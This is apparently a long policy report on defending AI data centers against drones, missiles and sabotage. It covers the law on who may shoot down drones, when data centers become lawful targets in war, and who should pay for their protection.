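Data centers are not among the priorities Guetlein named. They would benefit from a defense against a few North Korean missiles, because long-range interceptors cover whole regions. Data centers in northern Virginia might also benefit from stronger defenses around Washington. A campus in rural Texas or Indiana can't count on any protection from cruise missiles before the 2030s, if then.

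### Drones launched from inside the country

Being far from a war does not protect a data center from drones launched nearby, the method Ukraine used in Operation Spiderweb. Altman (2026), in *U.S. Not Prepared To Handle Drone Attack From Inside Homeland*, reports that Lieutenant General Joseph Jarrard, the deputy head of Northern Command, answered "No" in August when asked whether he could defend against a drone swarm inside the United States. The command lacks sensors in many places, and even where it can detect drones, it may have nothing nearby to stop them.

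Northern Command has portable kits for detecting and stopping small drones, which it sends to bases that ask for help. One kit defeated drones over an important American base in the first hours of the war with Iran. But a kit that arrives after a request is no use against a surprise attack. Because the kits are for military bases, a data center would have to rely on its own equipment, and the law limits how the owner may use it.

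The best American record of unexplained drones near critical sites comes from the nuclear industry. Operators filed 67 reports of drones over or near nuclear facilities between February 2024 and March 2026, according to *NRC Records* (Moltzen, 2026). In one case, five drones came within 100 feet of a reactor in Louisiana. Sightings are weak evidence of hostile intent, since hobbyists also fly drones where they shouldn't, but the reports show how easily a small drone can get close to some of the best-guarded civilian sites in the country.

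No comparable count exists for data centers. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) points out that no rule requires data center owners to report intrusions, so the authorities and the public seldom hear about them. The lack of known drone incidents at American data centers is therefore only slightly reassuring.

Police have already stopped one plot that combined explosive drones with anger about data centers. Five people were charged with planning to attack a crowd at a White House sports event on June 14, 2026, and data centers were among the group's grievances, the Miami Herald (2026) reported. The investigation began by luck, when a suspect's mother called the police, and radar would not have revealed the plot at that stage.

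### Sabotage on the ground

Plots against American data centers predate the current AI boom. In April 2021, the FBI arrested a Texas man who allegedly wanted to destroy an Amazon facility in Virginia and believed this would bring down "about 70% of the Internet". He had tried to get explosives from an undercover agent, according to The Star's *FBI* (2021). One building carries far less of the internet than he thought, but a successful attack could still have killed the people inside.

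Violence over AI increased in 2026, though much of it was aimed at people. In April, someone fired 13 bullets into the home of an Indianapolis councilor who had supported a data center, and investigators reportedly found a note reading "No Data Centers." Days later, a man allegedly attacked the home of an AI company's chief executive with a firebomb, which the Justice Department said damaged property and could have killed people. The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* cautions that two incidents don't amount to a movement and that most opposition to data centers is lawful. It also predicts that as data centers become more secure, attackers will turn to less protected targets, such as the equipment and contractors that data centers depend on.

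An attack in Arizona fits that prediction. In November, a man was indicted for allegedly bombing a substation that serves a data center in Mesa. Focal News' *Mesa Man Indicted in SRP Substation Bombing That Caused $148K in Damage* (2026) reported that the bomber was injured. The American Security Project mentions other homemade-explosive attacks on data center equipment but gives no dates, places or outcomes.

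In Europe, suspicion falls more often on states. Turkish police made 85 arrests over the September arson at a Starlink station in Poland, DCD reported. The attempted arson in Vilnius took place on the grounds of a Delska data center, and police had detained nobody by the next day, according to Daily Baltic's *Police continue search for suspects in attempted arson at SpaceX premises* (2026). Even if the arsonists in Vilnius were after Starlink equipment, a data center that hosts a politically sensitive customer becomes a target for some of that customer's enemies, and a fire meant for one tenant can damage the others.

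Insiders are harder to keep out than strangers. The American Security Project notes that no general federal rule requires background checks on people who work in AI data centers. Owners mostly set their own security standards, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). Some have installed biometric checkpoints and robot guard dogs, and some are building their own substations. Protection therefore varies widely between companies.

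### Could a $20,000 attack disable a $2 billion site?

The best-known estimate of the damage a cheap attack could do to an American AI data center comes from *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), written by two brothers who run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government. In November 2024 they visited a large company's data center with former special forces operators, one of whom said a strike on a key part of it could cost under $20,000. The site's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months and perhaps a year. The brothers concluded that an attacker with $20,000 to $30,000 could put a $2 billion facility out of action for more than six months.

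This rests on two people's judgment about one site, and outsiders can't check their reasoning because the published version leaves out the details, for good reason. The brothers also told TIME magazine about an attack on a similar data center that would have closed it for months if it had worked. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* gives no date, place or culprit for that attack. If it happened as described, it shows that somebody wanted to attack a data center and that such attacks can fail.

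The repair time is believable because Amazon and Yandex also faced months of repairs after the strikes of 2026. Perhaps only one cheap drone hit each of Amazon's UAE sites. However, Amazon may have been slow to rebuild because Iran could strike there again. Yandex got its main services running from other sites within weeks, so a building can stay closed far longer than its customers go without service.

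Attacks by individuals have done much less damage. The Mesa bombing caused nearly $148,000 in damage, less than a ten-thousandth of the price of a $2 billion site. The FBI estimated that radical environmentalists committed over 600 criminal acts between 1996 and 2002 and caused more than $43 million in damage, according to the Combating Terrorism Center. That averages only about $72,000 per act, though the total includes vandalism as well as arson. The Gladstone figure also leaves out the cost of trained people, preparation and failed attempts. It is a plausible estimate of the damage a skilled team could do if its attack went well, but a poor prediction of what the next attacker will do.

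The loss would also be smaller than the price of the site, because most of the computers would survive. At Epoch AI's prices, $2 billion buys about 53 megawatts of AI data center, which costs around $450 million a year to own and run, so six idle months would waste about $220 million.

That is still a strong argument for cheap protection. Harris and Harris report that simple, inexpensive additions could block the cheapest versions of the attack. Additions costing $5 million would pay for themselves if they lowered the chance of a six-month shutdown by about 2 percentage points over the life of the site. That should be an easy decision even for owners who think Harris and Harris exaggerate.

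### The United States, China and Europe compared

American companies build where they can get power and land. Vogt and Kollars report that two-thirds of new American facilities are planned for rural areas, where energy is cheaper, and that developers have proposed single sites of up to 11 gigawatts. No single site held more than 4% of American AI computing at the end of 2025, assuming the United States has at least half of the world's total. Campuses as large as those now proposed could raise that share considerably.

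China's government has more control over where data centers are built. In 2022, it launched the East Data, West Computing program, which steers data centers toward eight national hubs, including several in inland regions such as Guizhou, Gansu and Inner Mongolia. The main reasons were cheap power and land, but the policy also moves some computing away from the coast. Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is fairly small, with about a sixth of New Carlisle's capacity, though China may have larger sites that outsiders haven't measured.

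The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Data Centers at Risk* argues that China treats computing as part of its national defense. It says a 2024 Chinese initiative plans more than 300 data centers for combined commercial and military use, but it gives no source, so the number is uncertain. If the claim is right, the policy has a drawback for China, because openly military data centers would be more obvious targets in a war.

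China needs the extra distance more than the United States does. American forces in Japan and South Korea are already within cruise missile range of much of eastern China, while China would have to send its launchers across the Pacific to strike the United States. However, the Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe a dense air defense network that covers the mainland and extends about 550 kilometers out to sea. China has not said whether any of this network is assigned to data centers.

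European sites are closest to a likely attacker. Long-range drones launched from Russia could reach Finland, the Baltic states and most of Sweden, where companies are building large data centers for the cool climate and cheap power. These countries all belong to NATO, so an open strike would risk war with the alliance. Vogt and Kollars therefore expect Russia to favor "gray-zone" attacks, which stop short of open war and are hard to trace.

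| | United States | China | Northern and eastern Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range drones from a rival's land bases | Out of range | Eastern provinces in range | Mostly in range |
| Cruise missile launchers | Must come by sea or air, or fire across the Arctic | American bases and ships nearby | Russian territory and ships nearby |
| Air defense | Thin outside Washington | Dense, but few public details | Uneven and short of interceptors |
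| Who chooses the sites | Companies | Companies, steered by the state | Companies, within planning rules |
| Sabotage in the public record | Plots and small attacks by individuals | Very little information | Arson with suspected state links |

China would probably also repair damaged power equipment sooner than the United States. The Foreign Policy Research Institute says China makes over 70% of the world's transformer steel, while American buyers can wait more than four years for a large transformer. But China would have more trouble replacing its best AI chips, because the United States restricts their export.

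Saboteurs probably find China harder to work in, given its heavy surveillance and tight control of explosives. But such controls can fail. Ukraine drove trucks full of drones up to bomber bases in Russia, which is also closely policed. China's censors could also hide a successful attack, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that none has happened.

### Would war or sabotage come first?

Missiles could hit North American data centers in a limited war as well as an all-out one. Guillot testified that Russian doctrine envisions conventional cruise missile strikes on North American infrastructure to weaken political will and end a conflict on Russia's terms. That describes a limited war in which Russia tries to avoid a nuclear exchange. Guillot did not mention data centers, but they could be among the targets. Even such limited strikes would require the United States and Russia to be fighting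 each other already.

Data centers far from any war can still be attacked covertly, and small attacks are already happening. The American Security Project expects people in the United States to physically attack American data centers more often than foreign states do, which matches the record of 2026. Guillot similarly says that Iran's most practical way to hurt the American homeland is now to inspire attacks by people who live there.

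States can do far more damage, but they have reasons to wait. In February 2024, the US cybersecurity agency reported that Chinese hackers had kept access to American power, water and communications networks for at least five years so that they could disrupt them if a conflict broke out over Taiwan. An attacker who uses such access in peacetime reveals it and invites retaliation. A government that had prepared physical sabotage might save it for a crisis for the same reasons. The most damaging covert attacks could therefore come within days of the first missile strikes. A state might act sooner if it expected a rival's approaching AI breakthrough to leave it permanently behind.

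For an owner in Indiana or Texas, sabotage is the more urgent problem, but how much to spend on protection still depends on how likely it is. Suppose that once a decade a covert attack closes one of the 50 largest AI campuses for six months. Each campus then faces a 1-in-500 chance per year. Six idle months would cost a 1-gigawatt campus about $4.25 billion, so the expected loss is $8.5 million a year. That justifies better guards, background checks, spare parts and simple barriers, but not $50 million a year for point defense. Some sites in northern and eastern Europe may soon face enough risk to need point defense.

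## Who may legally shoot down a drone or missile over a data center?

In the United States, a data center's owner can't legally operate most point defenses. Guns, jammers and interceptor drones damage aircraft or disrupt radio signals, and federal law lets only certain government agencies do either. Ukraine lets companies form armed air defense groups, and Russia has loosened its ban on private counter-drone equipment. During a war, owners also have to consider whether armed protection could make the site or its guards lawful targets.

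### Why an American owner can't shoot

US law treats a drone as an aircraft, so a guard who shoots one down may break the Aircraft Sabotage Act, which carries up to 20 years in prison. In a joint advisory, four federal agencies (FAA, DOJ, FCC and DHS, 2020) list other laws an owner could break. Taking over a drone's controls might count as aircraft piracy or computer crime, and jamming its satellite navigation might count as interfering with a satellite. The advisory predates the current police powers, but Congress has not exempted data center owners from these laws.

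Jamming is also illegal under Section 333 of the Communications Act, which forbids anyone to willfully interfere with authorized radio communications. A jammer's signal can disrupt phones and emergency radios beyond the site's fence.

A guard who shot at an explosive drone to save lives might plead self-defense or necessity. But a company can't base its security plan on an argument that its guards would have to win in court. Missile defense is left to the armed forces.

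### What federal agents and local police may do

According to ASIS International's *U.S. Federal Agencies Issue Rule*, four federal departments have counter-drone powers: Defense, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security. Justice and Homeland Security get theirs from a 2018 law, 6 U.S.C. § 124n, which originally let them protect only certain facilities and assets.

Congress widened that law in December 2025 through the SAFER SKIES Act, part of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. Federal agents may now also disable drones when necessary to enforce the law or protect the public. State, local, tribal and territorial police and prison agencies gained similar powers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026). Those powers expire at the end of 2031.

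The law probably covers data centers, though it doesn't name them. The FCC's *Counter-UAS Spectrum Authority for State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement* (2026) quotes the wording, which lets police counter a credible threat to "people, facilities, and assets" as well as to critical infrastructure. A data center is plainly a facility. It is less certain to count as critical infrastructure, because the legal definition covers only infrastructure whose loss would have a debilitating effect on the country. A cloud site that runs hospital and payment systems is more likely to qualify than one that only trains AI models.

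Crowell & Moring's *DOJ and DHS Issue Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that police must normally give at least 30 days' notice before an operation to disable drones, and submit a signed plan at least seven days ahead. Police can meet these deadlines for a planned event such as a football match, but not for a surprise attack. Critical infrastructure sites can instead be covered by a standing plan that lasts up to 365 days, so an owner who wants police protection should ask the local force to apply for one.

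Police must also take a two-week FBI course in Alabama before they may disable a drone. Officers with only an online certificate may detect drones and warn their operators, but may not disable a drone even in an emergency.

By July 1, 2026, the FBI center had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies. Keeping two officers on duty at one site around the clock takes at least eight officers working 40 hours a week. All 61 could therefore have guarded about seven data centers, but most of the officers have other places to protect. Guarding the 50 largest AI campuses this way would take more than 400 officers.

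The permission to jam is also temporary. On July 2, the FCC gave qualified police agencies 180 days to use approved equipment, so the permission expires around December 29 unless the FCC extends it. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade group, has challenged the decision. It argues that Congress never exempted police from Section 333 and wants a monitored pilot program first, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026). CTIA's members have a commercial interest in keeping jammers away from their networks, but jamming does risk disrupting emergency calls.

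Congress included one kind of private company in the new scheme. A company that runs a prison under a government contract counts as a correctional agency, so its trained staff can qualify, but a data center company's guards can't. The FCC also says that Section 333 doesn't bar jamming by private parties who act for an authorized federal agency and meet federal radio standards. That might help at a site doing military work, but it wouldn't protect an owner acting alone.

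The law may change further. Holland & Knight (2026) reported in July that the defense bills for fiscal 2027 contained many counter-drone provisions, after police foiled a planned drone attack on a White House sports event.

### What an owner may do alone

Owners have more legal freedom to detect drones than to stop them. Radar, cameras and microphones seldom raise problems under surveillance law, though radar needs radio authorization. Reading the signals between a drone and its operator is riskier because it may break wiretapping laws. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Counter-UAS Operations* says private entities are limited to passive detection. CISA, the federal infrastructure security agency, suggests receivers for Remote ID, the identity and position signal that most drones must broadcast, though an attacker can switch it off. CISA also tells owners to consult a lawyer before using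 detection equipment.

| Action | Data center owner | Trained local police |
|---|---|---|
| Watch with radar, cameras or microphones | Yes, with any radio license needed | Yes |
| Read a drone's control signals | Legally risky | Yes, after the online course |
| Report a drone and its operator | Yes | Yes |
| Put up nets, walls and roofs | Yes, within building and aviation rules | Not their job |
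| Jam a drone or take control of it | No | Yes, after the FBI course and with radio permission |
| Shoot a drone down | No | Yes, after the FBI course, if the force is reasonable |

Fixed barriers are therefore the only physical defense an American owner can use without government help. A net bolted to the building is legally much safer than a net fired at a drone, because it stays in place until something flies into it. Owners near airports may have to notify the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before building tall frames.

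An owner can also try to have the airspace above the site closed to drones, but private companies currently need a government sponsor to apply, according to Venable (2026). In May 2026, the FAA (2026) proposed letting owners in 16 sectors, including information technology, apply directly. They would have to show that the site is critical infrastructure and that the restriction is necessary. The FAA's cost estimate for a scenario of just over 9,000 sites works out to roughly $2,300 to $3,400 per site per year.

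A closed zone won't stop an attacker, and the proposal gives site owners no right to disable a drone that enters. But most hobbyists would stay away, so guards and police could treat the remaining drones with more suspicion. Some commercial drones could still cross the zone if their operators notified the site and broadcast Remote ID.

### Britain, the European Union, Russia and Ukraine

Britain also leaves the use of force to the authorities. Its Wireless Telegraphy Act 2006 makes deliberate interference with radio a crime, and a 2021 law lets police order an operator to land a drone. The European Union has common rules for flying drones, but each member state remains responsible for its own national security, so a company has to check the rules on stopping drones in every EU country where it has a data center.

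Russia banned private companies from buying or using counter-drone weapons until it loosened the rules in 2026. Alexey Lukatsky, a consultant at the Russian security firm Positive Technologies, told the state outlet Vesti.ru in October that companies still had no specialists who could run such defenses. He expected data centers to add jammers and other counter-drone equipment, but thought they would still need the state's air defenses against missiles. The looser rules had therefore done little for data centers by the time Ukraine struck Yandex.

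Ukraine allows companies to form their own air defense groups but puts them under military command. This addresses two weaknesses of a purely private defense, because the military can tell the crews what is approaching from beyond the range of their own sensors and can order them to hold fire when a friendly aircraft is nearby. However, the company gives up some control over its crews, and the arrangement may change the crews' status under the law of war.

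### When is a data center a lawful target?

The law of war divides all objects into civilian objects, which nobody may attack, and military objectives. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* sets out the two-part test for a military objective. The object must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying or disabling it must offer a definite military advantage at the time.

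A data center that stores military intelligence or runs an army's AI systems easily meets the first part, but one that holds only park rangers' personnel records doesn't. The particular building has to serve the military now or be almost certain to do so later, so a contract between its owner and an army isn't enough. A campus that trains a commercial chatbot, for example, is civilian even if its owner sells other services to an army. Past use doesn't count either, so a data center where a company trained a military model last year is no longer a target on that ground if the army now runs the model elsewhere.

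The attacker has to judge each building separately. The Lieber Institute's *Wildberries and the Unit of Analysis in Targeting Law* applies this rule to Ukraine's strikes on the Russian retailer's warehouses, and argues that a whole company is the wrong unit to target. Iran's list of eighteen companies has the same flaw, since an Nvidia office doesn't become a lawful target just because soldiers use Nvidia chips.

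Some governments would go further and attack property whose only role in a war is to help the enemy pay for it. The United States has long accepted a version of this "war-sustaining" argument, which many lawyers reject. The Lieber Institute's *Ukraine’s Attacks on Oil Infrastructure and the “War-Sustaining” Debate* describes how the refinery strikes revived the dispute. If other governments applied the argument to computing, American companies' profitable AI data centers could become targets even if they did no military work.

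Many data centers have both civilian and military customers. If an army uses 20 of a building's 1,000 racks, the prevailing view is that the whole building becomes a military objective. Lawyers disagree about whether an attacker must count damage to the other 980 racks as civilian harm. The United States and Israel hold that the attacker doesn't have to, because nobody can bomb one part of such a building without harming the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that the attacker must count it, and must call off the attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain.

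Both sides agree that foreseeable deaths and injuries count, including indirect ones. An attacker should therefore consider the risk that patients will die if a strike stops a medical service. Difficulty reaching a bank account doesn't count unless it leads to physical harm such as hunger. The reported problems with blood sugar monitoring after the Yandex strikes could therefore matter legally, but missed taxis would not.

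Backups also affect this comparison. Just Security argues that a strike on one of several copies can still offer a definite advantage, but a smaller one. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), likewise says that a site can still be a target when there are backups elsewhere. But in the ICRC's view, backups should reduce the civilian harm that an attacker can justify.

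### Were the strikes of 2026 legal?

Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers "likely war crimes". Just Security is more cautious, because no public information shows whether any military was using the buildings. It notes that the United States generally requires cloud providers to keep its military data on American soil or on American bases, which makes sensitive American use of the buildings less likely. Buzatu's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) accepts that commercial data centers supporting military AI may be lawful targets in some circumstances.

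Iranian media said the aim of the strikes was to identify the data centers' role in supporting the enemy. That explanation is the best evidence against Iran, because an attacker must establish a building's role before attacking and treat it as civilian if in doubt. Unless Iran had evidence that it has not disclosed, the strikes on the UAE sites were probably unlawful. The damage in Bahrain in March is harder to judge because the drone may have been aimed at something else.

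*Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines the strikes by both Russia and Ukraine. ANNA News, a pro-war Russian outlet, reported only the paper's criticism of Ukraine for not showing that the Russian data centers had a military use. The objection is fair, but the law doesn't require an attacker to publish its intelligence, so Ukraine's silence alone doesn't prove a violation.

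The public explanations on both sides are weak. Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a "forced digital detox" (Meduza, *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a 'forced digital detox.'*, 2026), which describes an effect on the public, not a military gain. Zelensky said "We always respond in kind" (Hyatt, *'We always respond in kind'*, 2026), but retaliation isn't a legal justification here, because both countries have joined Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that forbids reprisals against civilian property.

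Zelensky's point about fewer Russian bots doesn't settle whether Yandex was a lawful target either. After NATO bombed Serbia's state television in 1999, a committee advising the UN war crimes prosecutor doubted that stopping propaganda would be enough on its own to justify the attack. Ukraine would have a much stronger case if Russian forces were using Yandex's computers to plan attacks or guide weapons. It made a similar argument about the Wildberries warehouses, which Zelensky said supplied drone parts. Just Security concluded that the warehouses were lawful targets if that was true.

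### How a defender can keep a site civilian

The defending state must also take feasible precautions to protect civilians from attacks. Klonowska and Schmitt (2026) stress in *Data Centers at War* that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers may determine the risks civilians face.

The simplest precaution is to keep military work out of shared buildings. South Korea has a separate defense data center, and Amazon sells the Pentagon self-contained modules that can be set up separately from its commercial sites. If an army has to share a building, it can at least avoid one that also serves hospitals or banks.

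*In the Line of Fire* (O'Grady, 2026) says companies can help by labeling military work and running it on separate equipment, but warns that many can't yet do this. It also suggests telling potential attackers that a site is civilian and what harm a strike would cause. This conflicts with cloud providers' habit of keeping customers' locations secret. But an attacker has to consider only the harm it can foresee, so a public statement that a region's hospitals depend on a site strengthens that site's legal claim to protection, though it might also attract an enemy that ignores the law.

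### Do guns and guards change the legal position?

An air defense gun is a military objective wherever it stands. Placing one beside a civilian data center doesn't make the data center a military objective, but an enemy may lawfully attack the gun and damage the building, as long as the expected civilian harm isn't excessive. Putting the gun on the roof is worse because the building then serves as a firing position, which can make it a military objective too.

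Where Additional Protocol I gives dams, dikes and nuclear power stations special protection, it also protects weapons placed there only to defend them. Data centers have no such exception, so weapons placed to defend them lack this protection. A defender can reduce the problem by putting guns some distance away, which also lets them engage drones earlier, or avoid it by using nets and concrete instead.

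The position of private crews is less clear. Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. O'Grady sets out the usual three-part test, which the ICRC published in 2009. The act must be likely to harm a side's military operations or protected people or objects, must cause that harm directly, and must be meant to help one side against the other.

Shooting down an enemy's drone meets the first two parts of the test. Whether it meets the third depends on what the guards are defending. The ICRC says that people who defend themselves or others against an unlawful attack are not taking part in hostilities. Guards can therefore argue that they keep their protection if a drone is attacking a civilian data center with staff inside. If the site is a lawful target because an army uses it, guards who defend it against that army's enemy are taking part in hostilities.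 Guards at an empty building have a weaker argument, because the ICRC's exception is for defending people.

This puts guards at a mixed-use site in a bad position because they may not know whether the building has military customers. Their employer should find out before arming them. Ordinary technicians are safer because repairing a cooling pump is very different from firing a gun, though UNIDIR warns that the distinction could become harder to draw as armies bring more private engineers near the front.

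Crews under military command may count as part of the armed forces, depending on how the state organizes them. If they do, an enemy can lawfully attack them even when they aren't firing. If captured, they are entitled to be treated as prisoners of war and can't be prosecuted merely for fighting. Civilian guards who take part in hostilities can be prosecuted for it. A company that joins a scheme like Ukraine's should tell its crews which status they will have and keep their posts away from the rest of its staff.

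### Who gives the order to fire?

Even a crew with clear legal authority has little time to use it. A propeller drone first seen 3 kilometers away arrives in one minute, and a jet-powered one in 20 seconds. If the gun takes 10 seconds to engage the jet-powered drone, the crew has 10 seconds left to identify it and get permission to fire.

In January 2020, an Iranian air defense crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran and killed all 176 people on board. An IRGC commander said the operator had mistaken it for a cruise missile, couldn't reach headquarters and had 10 seconds to decide. A data center's guards would have less experience than that trained military crew and probably a worse view of the air traffic around them.

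Armed forces reduce this danger by setting the rules before an attack. When no friendly aircraft are expected, commanders may let crews fire at anything they can't identify as friendly. At other times, crews may fire only at what they have identified as hostile. This works only if every crew is told when the rule changes, which is the best argument for putting company crews under military command. The same arrangement also protects the defender's own interceptor drones, which can look much like attacking drones.

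American police have to coordinate with the FAA before an operation and tell air traffic control within five minutes of switching on equipment to disable drones. The five-minute limit doesn't delay the response, but in that time an airliner approaching an airport at 300 kilometers per hour travels 25 kilometers. Police at a data center near an airport should therefore have a direct line to the control tower and agree in advance on what equipment they may use. Police must also decide that a threat is credible and respond in proportion, which is hard to do in seconds without clear instructions.

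Stopping a drone can also endanger people nearby. A jammed drone may crash in a neighboring street, and a destroyed one may drop its warhead there. The owner might save a cooling unit but be sued over an injured neighbor. Planners should therefore set in advance the directions in which crews may fire, and allow them to let a drone hit a protected part of the site when stopping it would bring a warhead down over houses.

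## Who should pay for the defense, and who should provide it?

Whoever operates a data center's defense doesn't have to be the one who pays for it. At most American airports, federal officers screen the passengers, who pay a security fee toward the cost. The government could similarly defend data centers and charge them a fee toward the cost.

American law largely settles who may use weapons, because only certain government agencies may jam or shoot down a drone. Owners may install nets, roofs and spare equipment themselves. The law leaves open who should pay for either kind of defense.

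### The case for the government

Protection from foreign attack is one of the oldest reasons for paying taxes. *In Russia, Private Companies Have Been Left to Pick Up the Tab* (Prokopenko, 2026) describes a bargain in which people and companies pay taxes and the state protects them and their property. A company that also has to buy its own air defense is therefore paying for protection twice.

But a duty to defend the country doesn't require giving every building its own air defenses. Commanders ration air defense even in wartime, and a taxpayer can support defending Indiana without wanting to buy interceptors for one company's campus there.

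Government money also makes sense because the losses spread beyond the owner, and an owner that counts only its own losses will spend too little on preventing harm to others. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in Bisnow, a property news site, warned that a strike on some data centers could disrupt much of economic life, as well as military operations if the armed forces used the site. After the strikes on Yandex, people who had never dealt with its cloud business couldn't pay for food.

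This argument is weaker for the largest AI campuses than for ordinary cloud sites. A campus that only trains models can close for months without interrupting anyone's payments. The owner would bear most of the loss, which would include a lot of money and perhaps its lead over competitors. Where the country's defense depends on the models, the government also has an interest in protecting the campus and could pay for that protection as part of its contract for the models.

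The third argument is that armed force needs a single command, because separate company crews could shoot down an airliner or each other's drones. That is a good reason for the state to control the shooting, but it doesn't determine who should pay. A company can pay for a crew that takes orders from the military, as Ukraine allows.

Emily Harding makes the case for federal help in CSIS's *Data Is Now the Front Line of Warfare*. Technology companies have capable security teams, Harding writes, but no air defenses and no $80 billion intelligence community. The article recommends three measures:

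- The United States should declare that it will treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on itself, without specifying which companies it means.
- It should give the companies priority access to intelligence, which they complain is often thin, inconsistent or late.
- It should consider acting as a backup insurer if private policies don't pay for acts of war.

Better intelligence is the easiest of these to justify. It costs the government little, and even a day's warning would let an operator copy its data and send most of its staff home. The declaration would probably have done little for Amazon in March, because the United States was already bombing Iran. It would also give companies that build in dangerous places a free guarantee, unless the government attached conditions. None of the three measures would place federal weapons at a data center. In a later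 CSIS article, *Data Is Physical; Its Security Must Be, Too*, Rajic (2026) also urges policymakers to consider physical protection.

### The case for the owners

Owners choose where to build, and they keep the profit. Companies went to the Gulf partly for its cheap land and energy, and they now know the danger. In October 2026, Iran's security chief warned that data centers would be targets if the fighting resumed. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations writes that Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google can't reasonably assure customers in the region that the disruption won't happen again. He expects the Gulf to remain risky for data centers long after the war. If taxpayers covered that risk, companies would have less reason to build somewhere safer.

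Governments sometimes influence where companies build data centers. Gulf governments courted the companies, President Trump helped present Stargate UAE at the White House, and China steers its data centers toward chosen regions. A government that wants a campus in a risky place for its own reasons should pay part of the cost of defending it. Risks can also change after construction. An owner who built in a peaceful country can't move the data center if a war starts ten years later, so charging the owner for that danger wouldn't improve the original decision, though it could influence whether the owner expands the site.

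The owners can also afford it. Spending $300 million on defense would add less than 0.2% to Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026. But some smaller cloud companies have much less to spend, and owners of any size will try to recover the money from customers. Nikita Tsaplin, who heads the Russian hosting company RUVDS, expects Russia's new security requirements to raise prices for users eventually, The Record reported. Customers would therefore partly pay for the defense even if a rule required owners to pay, which isn't necessarily unfair, since customers benefit from the protection.

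### The American rule for nuclear plants

The United States had a similar dispute in the 1960s, when a power company wanted to build two reactors at Turkey Point, about 40 kilometers south of Miami. Paul Siegel, who lived in Miami, argued that the company should first have to show that it could protect them against an attack from Cuba. He pointed out that the danger had to be judged over the reactors' whole working life, until about 2011, and not just by the politics of 1967.

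The Atomic Energy Commission, which then licensed reactors, refused to consider enemy attack and made its refusal a formal rule. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over the licensing, still has the rule, as *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* (1967). Under the rule, an applicant doesn't have to provide special protection against attack or sabotage by "an enemy of the United States, whether a foreign government or other person".

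The commission gave three main reasons for the rule, according to *Siegel v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1968), the D.C. Circuit decision that upheld it. A civilian company can't predict what weapons a foreign enemy will use or design a plant to withstand them all. The country traditionally leaves defense against such attacks to the military, so all citizens share the cost. And the information needed to judge the danger is often secret. The commission added that the same reasoning applied to other structures that play vital roles in the economy.

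The judges decided only that Congress had allowed the commission to ignore enemy attack when it licensed reactors. They didn't give anyone a right to military protection or order the armed forces to defend Turkey Point, and the NRC has since acknowledged that it can't demand a military deployment either. The owner has no duty to stop an enemy's bombers, even though the military has no specific duty to guard the plant.

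Nuclear plant owners have to guard against saboteurs. Under NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), their guards must be ready for several groups attacking from different directions, helped by an insider and armed with truck or boat bombs. The NRC set the limit at what a private security force can reasonably be expected to handle. It left out attacks from the air because stopping them takes military weapons. It also doubted that a company could identify a hostile aircraft and get permission to fire in time, and it worried about damage to the surrounding community.

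About 820 public comments on the rule asked for no-fly zones, air defenses or barriers such as shields of steel beams and cables. The NRC refused to require the shields, but it had already ordered owners to prepare ways to keep the reactor cool if a fire or explosion destroyed a large part of the plant. The owner therefore pays to limit the damage from an air attack, while the government is responsible for stopping the attack.

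Public Citizen, an American consumer group, challenged the rule in court. It argued that limiting the defense to what private guards can manage lets cost determine how well the public is protected. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 2009, but the objection has some merit. If an attack is too strong for the guards and no military unit is nearby, nobody is ready to stop it. The NRC answered that guards would still resist and that federal and local forces would come to help. That is more convincing for a siege than for a drone that arrives in a minute.

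The division between stopping an attack and surviving it would also suit data centers, but the 1967 wording would not, because a foreign agent and a local extremist can launch the same small drone from the same parking lot, and the owner may never learn which of them did. The 2007 approach works better because it depends on what it takes to stop the attack rather than on who launched it. The court in 1968 also accepted that making owners prove they could withstand a foreign enemy would stifle the nuclear industry, but requiring fire walls and nets would be unlikely to stifle the data center industry.

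American data centers have no equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to make them prepare for either kind of attack. According to the American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026), the industry also lacks the critical infrastructure designation that triggers federal coordination. Like nuclear plant owners, data center owners have little duty to stop an air attack, but they have nothing comparable to the plant owners' duties to guard against saboteurs and plan for losing part of the site.

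### How Russia and Ukraine divide the cost

Russia has left much of the cost of protecting industry to the owners. In April 2024, after drones attacked a refinery and a drone factory in Tatarstan, the region's head told industrialists that "no one will protect us but ourselves." Prokopenko reports that companies' spending on drone defense probably doubled in 2025. In August 2025 the head of Russia's main business lobby asked President Vladimir Putin to reimburse half of these costs and allow tax deductions. The Finance Ministry refused, calling the spending "one-off and individual". Prokopenko calls this burden on companies an unregistered tax on revenue.

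Russian companies also paid for most of the metal cages around refineries, according to Euromaidan Press' *Frontline report* (2025). Some Russian billionaires argued that the taxes that already fund the security forces should cover the cages. The state does run the missile batteries, and Putin has called up reservists to protect critical sites, which the defense ministry says include refineries (Ukrinform's *Putin orders deployment of reservists to protect ‘critical infrastructure’ from Ukrainian drones*).

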